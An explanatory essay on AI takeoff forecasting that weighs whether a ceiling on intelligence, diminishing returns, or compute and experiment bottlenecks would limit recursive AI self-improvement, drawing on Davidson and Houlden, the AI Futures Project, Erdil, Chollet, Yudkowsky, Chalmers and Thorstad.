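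Whether software progress speeds up depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. An improvement counts as one doubling of software if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. If *r* is 2, software doubles twice when the total effort doubles, which gives the company four times as much research labour. The next doubling of total effort requires twice as much work, but with four times the labour it takes half as long. If *r* is below 1, labour grows more slowly than the work, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

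Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r*₀ is the starting value and the ceiling is *N* doublings away, then after *i* doublings

*r* = *r*₀ × (1 − *i*/*N*).

Progress accelerates only while *r* is above 1, which means while

*i*/*N* < 1 − 1/*r*₀.

Progress therefore accelerates over a fraction 1 − 1/*r*₀ of the distance to the ceiling. This fraction is about 17% with Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of *r*₀ = 1.2, and 58% with *r*₀ = 2.4.

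The table applies this to ceilings at different distances, using Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions for everything else. Software recently doubled every three months, and automation makes this eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(0.3 × (1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. The last column gives the time needed to make as much AI progress as three years would bring at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so matching that through software alone would take six years' worth of software improvements, or 24 doublings.

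| Starting *r* | Doublings to the ceiling | Doublings with acceleration | Fastest pace, compared with the start | Time for three years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 | 3.3 | 1.08 times | never |
| 1.2 | 40 | 6.7 | 1.15 times | 11 months |
| 1.2 | 80 | 13 | 1.3 times | 7.5 months |
| 2.4 | 20 | 12 | 2.6 times | never |
| 2.4 | 40 | 23 | 6.5 times | 3.5 months |
| 2.4 | 80 | 47 | 40 times | 3.2 months |

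Davidson and Houlden count a doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software. The bottom of their range for the ceiling, six orders of magnitude, is therefore about 40 doublings of software away, and 80 doublings is a little beyond the middle of the range. A ceiling 20 doublings away would be lower than they consider likely, and it would rule out three years of progress from software alone, however favourable *r* was.

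With a starting *r* of 1.2, the acceleration is barely noticeable. If the ceiling were 40 doublings away, a company would still make three years of progress in 11 months, because automation made research eight times as fast at the outset. This initial speed-up is very uncertain, and Davidson and Houlden's range for it runs from 2 to 32. The same progress would take 44 months with a speed-up of 2 and less than three months with a speed-up of 32.

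When *r* starts at 2.4, raising the ceiling from 40 doublings to 80 makes little difference to the first three years of progress, but it later raises the peak pace from 6.5 times its starting value to 40 times.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from their ranges. They put the probability of at least three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and of at least ten years at about 20%. The probabilities of the same amounts of progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. Getting 30 years of progress in one year would require either a ceiling about 30 orders of magnitude away or a new approach to AI that improved capability without much more effective compute.

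The distance to the ceiling also affects the estimate of *r*₀. Davidson and Houlden put *r* at about 1.7 today, then reduce it because software will have improved by roughly three more orders of magnitude before AI automates research. With the ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, *r* falls by 0.17 per order of magnitude, to about 1.2. If the ceiling were only five orders of magnitude away, the same reasoning would give a starting *r* of 0.7, and progress would slow from the beginning.

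All of this assumes that *r* falls in a straight line, which Davidson and Houlden say could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns could collapse far from the ceiling if the remaining improvements required enormous experiments. They could also stay near their current level until the last order of magnitude, in which case progress would accelerate almost all the way to the ceiling even with an *r* of 1.2.

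### The shortage of experiments

Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas, and in the simulation that computing power stays fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that this could stop the acceleration. A standard formula for combining labour *L* and computing power *C* is

research input = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

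where ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Davidson and Houlden in effect set ρ to zero, so enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of chips. If ρ is negative, it can't. With *C* fixed at 1, even unlimited labour can't raise the research input above 2^(1/|ρ|), which is 2 when ρ is −1 and 32 when ρ is −0.2.

According to Epoch AI, nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, though labour and equipment are often hard to substitute for each other elsewhere in the economy. A strongly negative ρ would prevent a software intelligence explosion even if software were extremely far from its ceiling.

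### If one kind of system stalls

The simulation treats software as a single quantity that improves smoothly. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that it doesn't model the possibility that the current approach to AI stops producing progress soon after AI automates research. This could happen if transformers and hybrids had a ceiling that some other architecture didn't share.

The delay would depend on how much the stalled systems could help find their successor. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to invent it. If the stalled systems were no help, progress would stop for ten years. If they made research 1.7 times as fast, it would stop for about six years, and if they made it eight times as fast, for 15 months. A ceiling on current architectures would therefore delay a takeoff much more if it were below the level of a good AI researcher than if it were slightly above.

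Better architectures may also matter less than other improvements. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study that compared training datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better architectures did. Much of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better computer-generated text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other subjects. However, the study covers only past gains, and an architecture could still reach a point where better data no longer helps.

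### Research taste beyond the human range

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model gives a central role to *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI does all the coding, taste largely determines how much a company gets out of its limited supply of chips.

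The model gives the median researcher at an AI company a taste of 1. A one-in-a-thousand researcher, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7, meaning their choices are worth 3.7 times as much. In the model, AI taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, even beyond the level of the best person. An AI 9.3 standard deviations above the median would have a taste of about 3.7³, or 51. In a normal distribution, only about one person in 10²⁰ would be that far above average, so nobody has ever observed what such a researcher could do.

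This extrapolation determines whether progress accelerates. Each improvement in AI raises its research taste but also uses up some of the easier ideas. If taste grows faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before, even without more chips. With the parameters that Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, considered most likely, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last. But Lifland was very uncertain about those parameters, and the doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

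The model includes a limit on how good taste can get. In its forecasts, limits on intelligence usually make little difference to how quickly AI reaches superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI whose lead over the best people, at almost every mental task, is twice the best people's lead over a typical professional. A ceiling would have to be below or near that level to change these forecasts much.

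Since then, the group has revised its forecasts several times. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a new way to forecast that date, based on how much AI already speeds up software engineers, but their forecasts moved only slightly earlier.

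The largest change came in November, after METR, which evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the findings. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an internal index of capability tests. From October 2025, they gained about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra progress by October 2026.

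*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

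The new evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. According to 凤凰网, METR thinks growth in training compute can't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence. The 80% figure is also a guess.

Tests of research taste have given conflicting results. When Lifland and colleagues restricted their model to simulations that matched the observed acceleration, AI had typically reached the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That fits *TasteVal*, in which the best model did better than human experts, but not *TASTE*, in which models did worse than researchers. If current architectures stall on research taste, a takeoff could be much slower than these forecasts imply.

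### Erdil's slower forecast

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher formerly of Epoch AI, expects a much longer wait. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), Erdil gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. Extrapolating the revenue of the chip company NVIDIA gave seven or eight years, but Erdil expected its growth to slow, as the growth of internet companies did after 2000.

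Erdil gave three reasons to doubt that software alone could make progress much faster:

- A researcher's job is messy, so automating it may be nearly as hard as automating remote work in general.
- AI research needs experiments and real-world data, and more thinking can't replace these for long.
- Many important algorithms work only with large amounts of compute, so researchers who couldn't get more chips would find fewer of them.

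Erdil didn't consider these arguments very strong, and thought a software explosion was about as likely as not if they were wrong. Overall, Erdil gave a roughly 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of chips no more than doubled.

Erdil also expected AI workers to need a lot of computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at some longer tasks that involve many decisions. If this pattern continued, AI might need at least as much computing power as a brain to do the hardest parts of a person's job. In late 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips did about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, which would match four million brains if each brain did 10¹⁵. An AI company that replaced 1,000 researchers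 in the way Davidson and Houlden imagine would need the equivalent of 900,000 brains, or more than a fifth of that total. Chips are far more plentiful now, but a shortage could still slow the start of a takeoff.

In November 2026, Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed these questions on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produced AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In an earlier interview on the same podcast, his median had been around 2045 for a system that could do everything a remote worker does.

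Erdil said he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly over whether AI could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people to learn the same thing, to disappear quickly once AI automates its own research. Erdil thinks rapid growth is plausible once AI has automated much of the economy, because the economy could then produce far more chips and data. Neither forecast depends on a ceiling near the human level.

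The disagreement is partly about whether AI research is easy to check. Patel argues that it is, because researchers can measure prediction error on new text or see how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel therefore expects AI that is good mainly at AI research to produce improvements in everything else. One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't cheat on. If Wu is right, automating research would still help, but people might have to spend much of their time deciding what counts as an improvement.

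### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the limits of a clever brain

François Chollet made a more fundamental objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that a cleverer brain would gain little by itself, because intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), an online magazine, cites the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence".

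Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the intelligence-explosion hypothesis, answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over worlds without patterns, but he argued that some ways of learning are clearly more general than others in a world with patterns.

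The reply illustrates this with coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works well for only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession, which dates from the eighteenth century, adapts to the evidence. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next toss a 151/227 chance of heads, or about two thirds. The rule works for any coin with a fixed bias, but it can't recognise patterns in the order of the tosses. If heads, tails, tails kept repeating, it would settle on one third for heads, while a person would soon predict almost every toss. Solomonoff induction would learn that sequence and many others that people would miss. The existence of a more general learner is a counterargument to the claim that general intelligence is impossible in principle, though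 it doesn't show that anyone can build such a learner.

Chollet also doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would learn to control eight arms. Yudkowsky accepted that the part of the brain that controls movement might be too specialised for this, but expected people to learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. People can use the rest of their intelligence to compensate for an overly specialised ability, and an AI researcher could go further and design a better learner for the task.

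Chollet also argues that no individual has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own, though billions have had the chance. No individual has built an airliner alone either, but companies build them routinely. An AI company could run thousands of copies of its best researcher, and the copies could divide up the work and start from everything people have already written down.

Chollet's point about the environment is harder to dismiss. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that our environment is currently "acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". In AI research, the environment includes chips and experiments, so his point resembles Epoch AI's argument about fixed compute. That point could be right even if AI had no ceiling near the human level.

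Searching further ahead takes exponentially more computation, which gives some support to the idea that a cleverer system would gain little. This would limit the effects of a takeoff most in tasks where better judgement can't replace search, or where the necessary information doesn't exist, as in long-range weather forecasts. It would limit them less in mathematics, programming and AI research, where AI systems have recently made rapid progress.

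### Chalmers and Thorstad on diminishing returns

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion and considered whether limits on how intelligent a mind can be could prevent it. The laws of physics and computation may well set such limits, but Chalmers saw little reason to think people are close to them. Davidson and Houlden's list of possible gains over the brain supports his view.

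Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion requires both a distant limit on intelligence and what Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calls the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, an increase in intelligence always leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. An AI 10% more intelligent than its designers could therefore design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself.

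The outcome depends heavily on what happens to that 10%. The table shows three possibilities.

| Gain in each generation | Result |
|---|---|
| Always 10% | 1,000 times the starting level after 73 generations |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | Twice the starting level after about 620 generations, with no ceiling |
| 10%, then 9%, 8.1%, 7.3% and so on | Never more than about 2.65 times the starting level |

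In the last row, diminishing returns themselves produce a ceiling. In the middle row, intelligence could in principle grow forever, but the growth would take so many generations that it would not count as an explosion unless each generation were extremely short. An argument against rapid takeoff can therefore succeed without showing that a ceiling exists.

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues that diminishing returns are likely. Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. Chalmers suggests that Turing was only somewhat better at design but designed a computer, while most people design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. The comparison also treats intelligence and the ability to design computers as the same thing, although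 many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but less able to design one.

Thorstad supports this with evidence from other fields. Drug companies developed more than 40 approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, but the amount of research needed to keep up that pace grew 18-fold.

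Falling research productivity doesn't by itself prevent acceleration, though. In those 43 years, the number of transistors per chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which corresponds to an *r* of about 5. If better chips had produced proportionately more chip research, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. The comparison is rough because more transistors aren't equivalent to more researchers, and hardware progress eventually ran into the physical constraints that Thorstad also describes.

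Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing hardware. A chip in 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as one from 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a study in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence grows like this, even exponential progress in hardware would give only steady improvement.

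However, whether a gain is linear depends on how it is measured. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which each 400-point lead multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. If doubling computing power adds 50 points, eight doublings turn an even match into one where the stronger player's expected score is about 91%. Another eight raise this to 99%. The rating grows linearly with each doubling while the odds grow exponentially, and neither is obviously the true measure of intelligence. Diminishing returns on a test score are therefore weak evidence about how much practical power an AI would gain.

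Bottlenecks are probably Thorstad's best argument. If an AI could speed up nine tenths of a company's research without limit but not the remaining tenth, the research as a whole could become at most ten times as fast. That would be an enormous change by historical standards but far short of the most extreme forecasts. Thorstad quotes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Any ceiling would rule out infinite intelligence, but a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting level would by itself cut off only the last tenth of a month of growth. A bottleneck could also prevent much of the earlier growth.

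Growth can also end well short of any physical limit. In 1960, researchers fitted an accelerating curve to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. People began having fewer children long before they ran out of room, and the United Nations later projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion.

### Which arguments need a low ceiling?

Arguments about takeoff differ in whether they depend on a ceiling near the human level, on improvements getting harder to find, or on neither.

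| Argument | What it needs |
|---|---|
| AI will level off near the human level, whatever resources it gets | A low ceiling for every kind of mind that people could build |
| Current AI will stall until someone invents a new architecture | A low ceiling for current architectures only |
| Self-improvement will slow down after a few generations | Improvements that get harder to find quickly enough |
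| A shortage of chips, data or experiments will limit the pace | Neither |
| Automating the economy will produce far more chips and faster progress | Neither |
| Many fast copies of human-level AI will speed up research | Neither |

A low ceiling on software would also slow self-improvement, because Davidson and Houlden's *r* would start lower and fall faster. But self-improvement could slow down without a low ceiling. Thorstad could be right about diminishing returns even if the best possible AI were extremely capable, and Erdil could be right about experiments even if ideas never got harder to find.

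The argument from fast copies would hold even if no AI could exceed the best human researchers. A company with 30,000 AI systems as good as those researchers and 30 times as fast would get 900,000 years of expert thinking every year. A shortage of experiments could waste much of that effort, but progress could be extremely fast in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can often check their work without a laboratory.
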